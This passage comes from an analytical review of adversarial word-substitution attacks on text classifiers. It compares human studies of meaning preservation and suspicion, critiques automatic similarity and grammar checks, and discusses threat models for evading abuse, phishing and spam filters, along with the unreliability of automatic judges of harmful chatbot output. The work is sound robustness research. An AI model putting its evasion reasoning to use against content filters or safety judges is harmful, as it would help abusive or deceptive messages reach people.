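| Morris and colleagues | Yelp reviews | The same | 3.05 | 0.51 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and service reviews, up to 50 words | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | 2.47 | 0.49 |
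| Tonni and colleagues | Film snippets | Closeness, 1 (best) to 5 | 2.94 | 0.51 |
| Tonni and colleagues | Customer reviews from Trustpilot | The same | 2.82 | 0.54 |

Morris and colleagues' three averages combine to 3.28, which is closest to "Not sure". Jin and colleagues' results are far above all the others.

Sample size can't explain the difference. An average of 0.91 over 100 pairs would have a 95% confidence interval of only about 0.85 to 0.97, even if judges never answered "ambiguous", which would make the scores vary as much as possible.

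Text length doesn't explain the different verdicts either, since three of the groups used film review snippets from the same collection and got 0.91, 0.59 and 0.51. In Morris and colleagues' study, snippets of about 20 words and full reviews of about 215 words had nearly the same rating.

The number of judges is a more likely explanation. A confidence interval based on 100 texts accounts for chance in which texts were sampled, but not in who judged them. Jin and colleagues used two volunteers for each task, and if both were lenient, every score would have been too high. Morris and colleagues collected ten answers per text from online workers, so one lenient worker had little influence on the average.

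### Does "similar" get higher ratings than "same meaning"?

Morris and colleagues attribute the different verdicts to the wording of the question judges were asked, because sentences that share most of their words can seem similar even when their meanings differ. In one of their examples, TextFooler changes "hardly" to "just" in the film review snippet "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". Seven of the eight words stay the same, so a judge could reasonably call the sentences similar, but the new one no longer calls the film forgettable.

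The argument is plausible, but Morris and colleagues report no ratings of the same pairs under both questions. It also seems incomplete, because Tonni and colleagues asked how close the texts were, without mentioning meaning, and still got ratings as low as those for meaning preservation. However, they may have pushed ratings down by telling workers which sentence was "computer-altered" and colouring the changed words. Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes too. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention no highlighting and still got the lowest average, although their texts had more words changed than usual.

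The answer scale probably matters as well. Someone who agrees, but not strongly, that the meaning survives gives a 4 out of 5, which converts to 0.75. With only three options, the same person would probably choose "similar", which scores 1. Suppose that judges who would give a 4 or 5 choose "similar", those who would give a 3 choose "ambiguous", and the rest choose "dissimilar". The lowest five-point average that is compatible with a score of 0.91 comes from 91% of answers at 4 and 9% at 1:

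0.91 × 4 + 0.09 × 1 = 3.73

The coarser scale could therefore account for much of the gap, but not all of it, because Morris and colleagues' average for film snippets was 3.37. The remaining 0.36 points must have another cause, such as the wording, the two judges or looser synonyms.

Differences in English proficiency would have had the opposite effect. Jin and colleagues' judges were native speakers. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, native speakers gave altered texts an average of 2.15 out of 4 for meaning preservation across all nine attacks, compared with 2.26 for people with limited English and 2.00 for those with professional English. Native speakers said the attack had introduced grammatical errors in 45.0% of texts, compared with 31.7% for people with limited English. Fluent readers were slightly stricter, but average meaning ratings differed by less than a tenth of the scale between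 any two groups.

Jin and colleagues' result on meaning therefore conflicts with the later ones. The later results deserve more weight, because three groups reached them with different questions and many more judges. Workers who spread their answers over the whole scale can also produce an average near the midpoint. This is unlikely for Morris and colleagues, whose workers gave an average of 4.18 to film snippets from a stricter version of TextFooler.

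### Results that only seem to conflict

Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' findings, because Jin and colleagues never asked about suspicion. Their nearest question was about grammar, and their judges rated the original film snippets 4.22 out of 5 on average and the altered ones 4.01. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants said that TextFooler had introduced errors in 50.5% of its texts. These two results can both be true. If half the texts contain a new error and each error lowers a text's rating by 0.4 points, the average falls by 0.2, which is about the drop Jin and colleagues found.

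A study's verdict can depend heavily on which question readers answer. Many of the 603 altered film snippets in the closeness study passed as human writing when read alone but looked clearly different beside the original. Tonni and colleagues had already collected suspicion ratings for the same altered texts from readers who saw them without the originals. About 69% of the texts received one of the two most favourable scores for suspicion, but only 42% did for closeness. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.58, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

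### A conflict about the same question

Two studies asked whether readers suspect a text, and they ranked TextFooler and BAE in opposite orders. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected TextFooler's texts more often than BAE's (61.5% against 50.6%). In Tonni and colleagues' suspicion study, workers gave one of the two most suspicious scores to 35% of BAE's texts and 21% of TextFooler's. The researchers write that they are not sure what caused the reversal.

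The amount of changed text is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In the suspicion study, BAE's texts shared slightly more words and short phrases with their originals than TextFooler's did, yet readers found BAE's more suspicious. Chance may partly explain the earlier survey's result. If readers suspected both attacks equally, samples of that size would show a gap of 11 points or more only about 2% of the time, but the survey's nine attacks allow 36 such comparisons, so a gap that large is more likely to appear in at least one of them. The difference in the suspicion study is much too large to be due to chance, but that study covers only film snippets, while the survey also included Yelp reviews and short IMDB reviews.

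### How much did the judges disagree?

In the closeness study, three workers rated each of 63 film snippets and 300 Trustpilot reviews. Tonni and colleagues measured disagreement as they had for suspicion, by averaging the distances of a text's three ratings from their median. For example, ratings of 2, 3 and 5 have a median of 3 and distances of 1, 0 and 2, so the disagreement is 1.

With three ratings, the distances always add up to the gap between the highest and the lowest, so the formula is

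disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 3

The averages were 0.61 for film snippets and 0.62 for Trustpilot reviews, out of a possible 1.33. The most and least favourable ratings of a text were therefore about 1.85 points apart on average, on a scale that spans four points. All three workers gave the same rating to 14% of the snippets and 7% of the reviews.

These values need a comparison with chance, because workers who mostly use the middle of the scale will often agree by accident. Let F₁ be the share of ratings equal to 1, F₂ the share equal to 1 or 2, and so on up to F₄. If each worker drew a rating at random from the overall distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of three would be

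3F₁(1 − F₁) + 3F₂(1 − F₂) + 3F₃(1 − F₃) + 3F₄(1 − F₄)

| Texts | Observed disagreement | Expected from random ratings | Observed unanimous | Expected unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film snippets | 0.61 | 0.77 | 14% | 4% |
| Trustpilot reviews | 0.62 | 0.56 | 7% | 8% |

Workers agreed somewhat more than random ratings would for film snippets, but not for Trustpilot reviews. One reason is that a third of the reviews with three ratings contained altered names, such as "porcelain" for "china", and workers disagreed more about those (0.72). But disagreement about the remaining 200 reviews was still 0.56, the same as for random ratings. The figure for random ratings may be slightly too low, because the published distribution uses the median for texts with three ratings, and medians vary less than single ratings.

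One worker's rating of a Trustpilot review barely predicts another worker's rating of the same review. Tonni and colleagues describe the ratings as reasonably reliable, which may be fair for averages over hundreds of texts.

This affects their test of an improved attack. They took the 449 Trustpilot reviews with the worst closeness scores (4 or 5) and attacked the originals again with new constraints, which protect names, keep word forms consistent and reject foreign words. The new versions scored better in 247 cases, or 55%. With ratings this noisy, many of the old versions would also have scored better if rated again. If second ratings were unrelated to the first, about 79% would have improved without any change to the text. They then recalculated the overall average using the new version only where it had scored better, so the average was bound to improve. It went from 2.82 to 2.54. They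 would have needed new ratings of the old versions as well to find out whether the constraints helped.

Morris and colleagues' ten judges also disagreed with one another. On average, 5.09 of them chose the most common of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if they had picked at random. Some agreed that the meaning had survived and others disagreed, so the overall average of 3.28, which is close to "Not sure", doesn't mean that most judges were unsure.

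### A requirement about "people" when people disagree

If three readers rate an altered text's closeness to the original as 1, 3 and 5, the verdict depends on whether the text must seem close to the average reader, to most readers or to every reader. For labels, researchers have largely settled on a majority vote. For closeness, suspicion and meaning preservation, they usually report an average over many texts and readers, which doesn't show how many readers would accept any particular text.

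Disagreement can also arise because the same reader may judge the same text differently a second time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring agreement between annotators and also checking whether each annotator gives the same answer when shown the same item again. Its review of language-processing research found that such checks are extremely uncommon, and none of the four groups reports one.

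The two sources of disagreement need different remedies. If a reader's answers vary from one day to the next, collecting more ratings averages out the noise. If some readers consistently accept "idling film" and others consistently reject it, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of the size of each group. In that case, the requirement has to specify which readers it applies to and what share of them must accept the text.

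## Can automatic measures or language models replace annotators?

An attack tries far too many versions of a text for people to judge them all. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on film snippets, it submitted an average of 77 versions of each snippet to BERT. They paid six cents per rating of meaning, so ten ratings of every version would have cost about $46 per snippet. Attacks therefore filter candidates with automatic measures. It is harder to use such measures to judge the finished texts, because those texts have already passed the attack's filter.

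### What the measures compute

Edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two texts, is useful for limiting typos but ignores meaning. Changing "not" to "now" takes one edit and can reverse a review, while changing "good" to "fine" takes four and barely changes the meaning.

Word vectors come closer to meaning. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and programs usually compare two of them by cosine similarity:

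cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two word vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Programs usually learn a word's vector from the words that appear near it, and antonyms tend to appear near the same words. Suppose that in a small collection of texts, "superb" occurs 9 times near "acting", 7 times near "film" and never near "wheel". The counts for "dreadful" are 8, 8 and 0, and those for "bicycle" are 0, 1 and 9. The cosine similarity of "superb" and "dreadful" is then 0.99, and that of "superb" and "bicycle" is 0.07. "Superb" and "dreadful" score high because people use both adjectives about films, even though one is praise and the other is criticism.

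TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" word vectors, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether a threshold on these vectors can separate synonyms that fit the sentence from other words. On their measure, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The vectors scored 0.980 against antonyms and 0.900 against random common words, so the adjustment works. They scored only 0.627 against synonyms of a different sense of the word, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. A higher threshold therefore favours changes such as "recommend" to "recommends", which often break the grammar.

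A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one vector. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example of how encoders treat antonyms. A program changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses, gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.93.

A very simple encoder that averages word vectors shows how this can happen. Assume that all the vectors have the same length and that the words within a sentence are unrelated to one another. If an attack replaces k of n words, and each replacement has a similarity of c to the original word, then

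sentence similarity = 1 − k(1 − c)/n

Replacing two of five words gives 0.92 when c = 0.8, and replacing one word in a 15-word passage with a completely unrelated one gives 0.93.

Real encoders are more complex, but Chiang and Lee found them similarly insensitive. They took news items that TextFooler had altered and replaced up to ten of the attacked words with words of one type, such as synonyms or antonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder's average similarity score stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often accept scores of 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.

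Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | preceding words))

A garbled sentence has a high perplexity, but so does a correct sentence with rare words. The perplexity formula doesn't use the original text, so it can't detect a change of meaning. Morris's program did compare each new word with the one it replaced, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It rejected new words that were at least 7.4 times less likely than the originals (a drop of 2 or more in the natural logarithm of the probability), but it accepted "women" and "standing".

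Grammar checkers look for errors directly. Most of these studies use LanguageTool, which combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. Morris and colleagues ran it on 3,115 altered texts and their originals. One rule covers phrases like "i can't compares", where the verb should be in its base form. LanguageTool found 25 such errors in the originals and 328 in the altered texts. It would not be expected to flag "Two women are standing down", which is grammatical.

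### Setting the thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler. They first asked online workers how far they agreed that replacing one word in a pair with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the word pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02, looked at the average answer in each group and raised the threshold from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9.

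The researchers kept the word threshold in place and generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts per threshold, and at 0.98 the workers agreed on average that the altered texts kept the original meaning. The researchers also added LanguageTool to prevent the attack from introducing any error that the tool detects.

The table gives the success rates of the original attack, the tightened attack and three ablations (versions of the tightened attack, each with one check removed).

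| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Tightened attack | No word check | No sentence check | No grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% or 14.3% (the paper gives both) | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

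The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than for the original attack, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar checker still in place. Workers had rated the sentence thresholds only for texts that already met the word threshold, so their ratings don't show that 0.98 would preserve meaning by itself. That threshold also applies to scores from a particular encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, and can't simply be transferred to the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores may be distributed differently.

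The tightened attack preserved meaning better. Its average rating was above the researchers' standard of 4 on MR and IMDB (4.06) and slightly below it on Yelp (3.94). In ten randomly chosen attempts on film snippets, the original attack succeeded nine times and the tightened one once. Where both succeeded, the original attack changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", and the tightened one changed it to "some clever traits".

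Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to word substitution when the changes have to preserve meaning and grammar. But their 10.6% success rate on MR doesn't measure the share of snippets that have a genuine adversarial example. Some texts that meet the thresholds still change the meaning, which inflates the figure. The thresholds also reject some good replacements, and the search may miss others, which lowers it. With the search method from Alzantot and colleagues' attack, success rose to 12.0%, but the search needed about 160 times as many queries to the model.

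*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers accepted some replacements that score well below 0.9 and 0.98, so thresholds at those values would reject some replacements that people accept. The paper also confirms that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not with the original. This check hardly restrained the attack. On AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, removing it raised the attack's success rate only from 85.0% to 88.8%, while comparing each version with the original text, at almost the same threshold, cut the rate to 25.0%. On Yelp reviews, the success rate was 90.5% with TextFooler's check, 91.4% without it, and 49.2% when each version was compared with the original.

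### How many of the replacements are synonyms?

Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual word replacements from four attacks. For each attack, ten workers rated 100 word pairs from 1 to 7 on how far they agreed that the replacement generally preserves meaning. The researchers also collected judgements of 100 replacements per attack shown within a short passage.

The workers needed careful instructions. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added a note explaining the difference and included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to identify unreliable workers.

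In the table, "acceptable" means an average rating above 5, which stands for "Somewhat Agree".

| Attack | Average, words alone | Acceptable, words alone | Average, in context | Acceptable, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERTAttack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the lowest ratings, even though its sentence-similarity check was the strictest of the three attacks that use one. It requires a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.936, while BERTAttack requires only 0.2. Neither attack checks whether the word its language model suggests is similar to the original. When the researchers added a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, BAE's success rate on AG News fell from 14.3% to 0.3%, and BERTAttack's fell from 79.4% to 20.7%.

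The measures are still informative. Across all 400 replacements shown in context, workers were more likely to accept those with higher word or sentence similarity. However, a measure that correlates well with human judgement across varied replacements can still filter one attack's output poorly.

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Its average rating fell by more than a point when workers saw the context, and Chiang and Lee's results suggest why. They examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news items. They used a program to identify the sense of each original word, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense.

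Only 20.2% of the replacements from WordNet were synonyms of the word in the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in some other sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word. In Chiang and Lee's example, the review "I highly recommend it" uses "recommend" to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a suitable replacement. WordNet also lists "urge", but that matches the sense of pushing for something, so "I highly urge it" doesn't express a good opinion of the film.

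The 20.2% figure depends on the program that identified the senses. When the program chose the wrong sense, the analysis may have counted a good synonym as a bad one. But Hauser and colleagues' workers, who didn't use WordNet, accepted only 13% of PWWS's replacements in context, so most were unsuitable by both measures.

Chiang and Lee also looked at the 30 candidates that other methods generate for each word. Of the candidates from counter-fitted vectors, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the word. The remaining 27.22 had none of these relations in WordNet. When BERT generated candidates for a blanked-out word, an average of only 0.08 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and 0.06 were antonyms. The candidates were counted before any constraint filtered them. The counts also rely on WordNet being complete,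 and no annotator checked whether the unlisted words would have been acceptable.

### From single replacements to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the four attacks' successful texts fail to preserve meaning. This is an estimate, because workers judged only individual replacements. If q is the share of replacements that are acceptable and p(i) is the share of texts with i replacements, the estimated share of texts with only acceptable replacements is

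Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24 in context, so a text has a 24% chance of passing with one replacement, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. Averaged over the number of replacements TextFooler actually makes, the chance is about 4%.

The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is probably too high, because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. The estimate may also be too low, because some texts may be easier to alter acceptably than others. If q were 0.48 in half of the texts and 0 in the rest, the average would still be 0.24, but 11.5% of texts with two replacements would pass instead of 5.8%.

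Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues usually gave TextFooler's texts the original label. So even if the 4% is right, it doesn't mean that the other 96% of the texts change their label.

### What grammar checkers miss

Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool on sentences with a known number of errors. They took 1,039 sentences in which it found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes a sentence ungrammatical. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, but LanguageTool detected an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence.

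Morris and colleagues report that the tightened TextFooler introduced grammatical errors in 0% of texts. But they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count the errors, which almost guaranteed this result. Chiang and Lee say the tightened attack often produces ungrammatical verb forms. They attribute this to the combination of a high word threshold, which favours other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool, which misses many of the resulting errors.

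Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the grammar checker LanguageTool with people. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, whereas participants who saw both versions said that the attack had added errors in 40.6%. LanguageTool's figure includes any errors that were already in the originals, so counting only new errors would widen the gap. But some of the gap may come from participants reporting odd phrases as errors. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but breaks no rule of grammar.

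Their finding that grammatical errors don't make readers more suspicious may be due to reversed answers, and the results across all nine attacks support this explanation. The more often participants said that an attack had added errors, the less often the paper reports that they found errors in that attack's texts when shown alone. The correlation is −0.91, although the two questions used different texts. The researchers have released the individual answers, so a recount could settle whether they were reversed.

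### A search finds the checker's mistakes

Many of these measures are themselves models and can be wrong. Morris calls a text that fools the measure a second-order adversarial example. In one case, the first sentence of an entailment pair says that two bearded men sit side by side. When the second sentence is changed from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", the entailment model correctly switches from entailment to contradiction. The encoder wrongly scored the original and changed sentences as similar, so an ordinary attack would count the example as a failure of the entailment model.

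Wrongly accepted candidates can make up most of an attack's reported successes even when the automatic checker is accurate. Suppose an attack tries 1,000 candidate texts, of which 100 preserve the original meaning. The checker accepts all 100 and wrongly accepts 45 of the other 900, so it is right 95.5% of the time. The attacked model changes its answer on 2 of the 100 good candidates and on 30 of the 45 bad ones, where the new answer is often correct because the meaning has changed. Of the 32 reported successes, 30 are texts the checker should have rejected.

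Morris directly tested how easily two similarity measures, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, can be fooled. BERTScore matches the words of two texts using vectors that depend on context. His program replaced at least three words in a text with antonyms from WordNet and looked for versions that the measure still scored as similar. For each measure, he also ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine models and compared how often the two kinds of attack succeeded as the threshold varied. He summarised the comparison in a score that is higher when many synonym examples pass the threshold before many antonym ones do.

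The encoder did better than BERTScore on all nine models, with scores from 0.383 to 0.730, while BERTScore's ranged from 0.290 to 0.590. Yet BERTScore had done better on two fixed collections of sentence pairs designed to resemble adversarial changes. On one of them, it ranked a true paraphrase above a false one 71.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the encoder. Good results on a fixed test therefore don't guarantee that a measure will perform well when a program searches for its mistakes.

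At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are genuine errors of the attacked model. The comparison can't establish that, because he counted every success of the synonym attack as genuine without asking people. The antonym attack also had to change three words, while an ordinary attack can ruin the meaning with one unsuitable synonym, as TextFooler did when it replaced "ride" with "motorbike".

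### Language models as judges

A large language model can answer the same questions as an annotator, such as what sentiment a text expresses or whether two versions mean the same thing. Unlike a comparison of isolated words, it can take context into account. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) presents an attack that uses such models to alter texts. The attack did significantly better than earlier ones in evaluations by people and by GPT-4. This agreement is encouraging, but a model and a group of people can prefer the same attack on average and still disagree about many individual texts. GPT-4 may also favour wording from another language model.

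Simple agreement with people is a poor test of such a judge. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, a program that always repeated the dataset's label would have matched 85.9% of participants' answers about TextFooler's texts. Participants also disagreed with the dataset about some unaltered texts, so a careful judge might score little better than this program. It would be more useful to report how often the judge also relabelled the texts that people relabelled, and how often it wrongly relabelled the others.

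*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides indirect evidence that judges can fail on adversarial material. It compared automatic judges of harmful chatbot output with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the output came from attacks.

How far researchers can trust a judge also depends on how they use it. If a language model labels the texts only after the attack has finished, the search can't have selected for that model's mistakes, although texts that fool one model sometimes fool another. If the attack has to satisfy the judge at every step, the search will favour texts that the judge gets wrong. Its agreement with people on ordinary texts, or on texts from earlier attacks, then no longer shows how accurate it is on the new ones.

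## When does an attack need to go unnoticed?

An attack needs to go unnoticed only if a reader who notices the alteration could spoil it. Someone who insults a stranger online loses little if the stranger sees that the wording is odd. Someone who sends a phishing email, posing as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money, could lose the victim. Security researchers record these differences in a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what they can change and who will read the result. They disagree about which threat models are realistic for text, and therefore about how much it matters that readers find altered texts suspicious.

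### Starting from a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers who claim to improve security should start with a system someone would want to attack. They examined work on defending models, mostly image models, against small changes. Well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may alter it within a norm limit. They propose five broader categories, based on what the attacker can submit.

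| Category | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An unlicensed stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to get past a camera and guards |
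| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries certain content | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face shown to a stolen phone |

People who watch an unlicensed stream of a match want to see the game and will put up with obvious cropping, so the attacker only has to evade the copyright filter.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. Subtlety can help an attacker deny responsibility or keep using an attack for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input. A common example in the literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, though Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes less skill.

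In their "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and waits for the model to get one wrong. This meets the indistinguishability condition because x' and x are the same. Many defences against small changes make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

They also show that a defence built for the wrong rules can fail. One model for handwritten digits had withstood attacks within a max norm of 0.3. When the researchers allowed any change to the background that left the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image fooled it after a median of six attempts.

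"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) calls its scenarios sketches, and its failure to find a case where an attack must go unnoticed doesn't prove that none exists. The paper also accepts that small changes can be worth studying for reasons other than security. Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to introduce the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

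### A message that only has to get through

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, apply a similar argument to text. Someone who sends abuse wants to get past the filter and convey the abusive meaning, and how much of the text changes makes no difference to either goal. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the malicious meaning and using few queries above small changes and good writing.

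They consider other common assumptions unrealistic too. Real attackers usually see only whether a message was accepted, not the model's confidence. Attackers are also unlikely to submit hundreds of versions of a message, and many know nothing about language technology.

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple attack using rules of thumb, based partly on how real users evade filters. They compared it with published attacks on a BERT model. The success rates and query counts below are for one collection of hateful and offensive tweets. Annotators scored how well altered texts from the abuse-detection task preserved the abusive meaning, with a maximum score of 2.

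| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Abusive meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting (misspells words) | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 |
| BERTAttack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107.2 | 0.94 |

The word-substitution attacks often lost the meaning the sender wanted to convey, but Asthana and colleagues found that about 81% of altered abusive comments kept their label. Keeping a comment abusive in some way may be easier than preserving the original insult.

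This supports the argument where the messages are abusive, but the evidence is weaker for deceptive texts, because the researchers measured writing quality with automatic tools and didn't ask readers whether they would believe the texts. On their two spam collections, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time. They acknowledge that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants when they are fluent and natural, and would give up fluency only where it conflicts with a more important goal.

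### A message that has to be believed

Dyrmishi and colleagues make the case for natural-looking text, though they don't answer Chen and colleagues directly. They argue that fake news, phishing and hate speech are ultimately aimed at people, so the text has to work on readers as well as fool the filter. Altered hate speech fails if readers don't perceive it as hateful, and a phishing email fails if its awkward wording gives it away. In one of their examples, a fake news story evades a detector after a program changes its names, but the story now refers to a "Donald Hobo".

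Tonni and colleagues also give phishing as an example, and note that security training teaches people to look for errors. Another of their examples is fake reviews, which fail if shoppers dismiss them as computer-generated.

The two positions lead to different choices of attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues left misspelling attacks out of their survey because readers easily notice them and spell-checkers can reverse them. Chen and colleagues say that real attackers mostly use such changes. Each choice makes sense for a different threat model, since an insult still works when it is misspelled, but misspellings in a fake bank email can make the reader suspicious.

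Not every piece of adversarial hate speech needs to look natural, because a person who notices that an insult has been altered has still read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves conclude that the right criteria depend on the use case and threat model.

Their survey results show how much the choice matters. Participants gave 71.86% of altered texts the recorded label, and did not suspect 39.67%. If an attack only has to preserve the label, the first figure is its success rate among readers. If the text also has to avoid suspicion, the rate can't exceed 39.67%, and it could be as low as

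71.86% + 39.67% − 100% = 11.53%

The texts were reviews rather than phishing emails, so these percentages only illustrate the size of the effect.

### What each kind of attacker needs

A deceptive text works only if its victims mislabel it. For example, a recipient who recognises an email as phishing won't send a password. For such texts, h in the label condition must represent an informed judge, while suspicion must be measured among ordinary recipients. The sentiment studies didn't face this problem, because readers of a review have no reason to misjudge whether it is favourable.

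Rewording doesn't change who wrote a fake review or where a plagiarised essay came from, so the label condition holds automatically. But the attacker still needs the review to recommend the product or the essay to earn a good mark.

| Case | Does the label have to survive? | Is low suspicion needed? | Is closeness to the original needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive message | Yes, the target has to recognise the abuse | No, the insult works even if the target notices the alteration | No, the target hasn't seen the original |
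| Phishing email | Yes, as judged by an informed person; the recipient has to misjudge it | Yes, a suspicious recipient may not respond | No, the recipient hasn't seen the original |
| Fake review | It survives automatically; the recommendation also has to survive | Yes, shoppers may ignore a review that looks fake | No, shoppers see only one version |
| Plagiarised essay | It survives automatically; the quality also has to survive | Yes, a suspicious marker may investigate | No, resemblance to the source increases the risk of discovery |
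| Shared illegal document | Yes, along with the content that readers want | No, the readers are on the attacker's side | Only in content; they don't mind visible changes |
| Robustness test with no attacker | Yes, unless the tester knows the new correct label | Only if the test is meant to cover natural-looking text | No, but it makes reusing the original label safer |

None of these cases requires strict indistinguishability. An attacker who tampers with a document might want it if the author has kept a copy, but a program that compares the two files would find any change to the text.

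Researchers disagree about the last row, altered texts used to train more robust models. Zhang and colleagues consider obvious errors acceptable only for this purpose, while Chen and colleagues say this is the purpose for which keeping changes small matters. The answer probably depends on which inputs the model will receive. Misspelled training texts are useful if users misspell words and the label copied from the original text is still correct.

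### Is the label condition always needed?

Unless people have relabeled an altered text, researchers need the label condition to show that the model's changed answer is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that only a limited number of the attacks they reviewed took this into account.

An attacker may not care whether the model has made a mistake. Suppose a student keeps revising an essay until an automatic marker gives it a higher grade. If the revisions have improved the essay, the student has succeeded and the higher grade is correct. The label condition has failed, but that matters only to a researcher who wants to show that the marker made an error.

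Other attackers want a wrong output and don't need anyone to understand the input. Someone could flood a complaints system with gibberish that its classifier marks as urgent, wasting the staff's time. Even if the gibberish started out as a sensible complaint, it doesn't have to keep that complaint's label, because marking gibberish as urgent is already an error.

Some inputs have no original x, such as an image that a spammer designs from scratch to carry an advertisement past a filter. Without x, the label condition can't apply, so someone has to label the input itself.

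### AdvScore compares people with models

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure for questions that have no original version. Their AdvScore is high when skilled people answer a question correctly and AI models don't. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and discriminability γ for each question. The probability of a correct answer is

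p = σ(γ(β − θ))

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. If γ is high, the chance of answering correctly depends strongly on skill. For an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the American state or the country, γ is close to 0, so everyone has a probability of about 0.5 of answering correctly.

The margin μ is the probability for skilled people minus the probability for skilled models. "Skilled" means above the average of their own group. The score for a question is

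AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here δ measures how much the estimated probabilities vary among the most skilled people and is meant to penalise ambiguous questions. The value κ lies between 0 and 1 and rewards questions that separate subjects by skill.

Suppose skilled people have a skill of 1, skilled models have a skill of 0, and a question's difficulty is 0.5. If γ is 2, the probabilities are 73% and 27%, so the margin is 0.46. If γ is 0.1, they are 51% and 49%, and the margin is 0.025. The margin is therefore already small for an ambiguous question. The discount adds little, because when γ is close to 0, all the experts have nearly the same estimated probability and δ is also close to 0.

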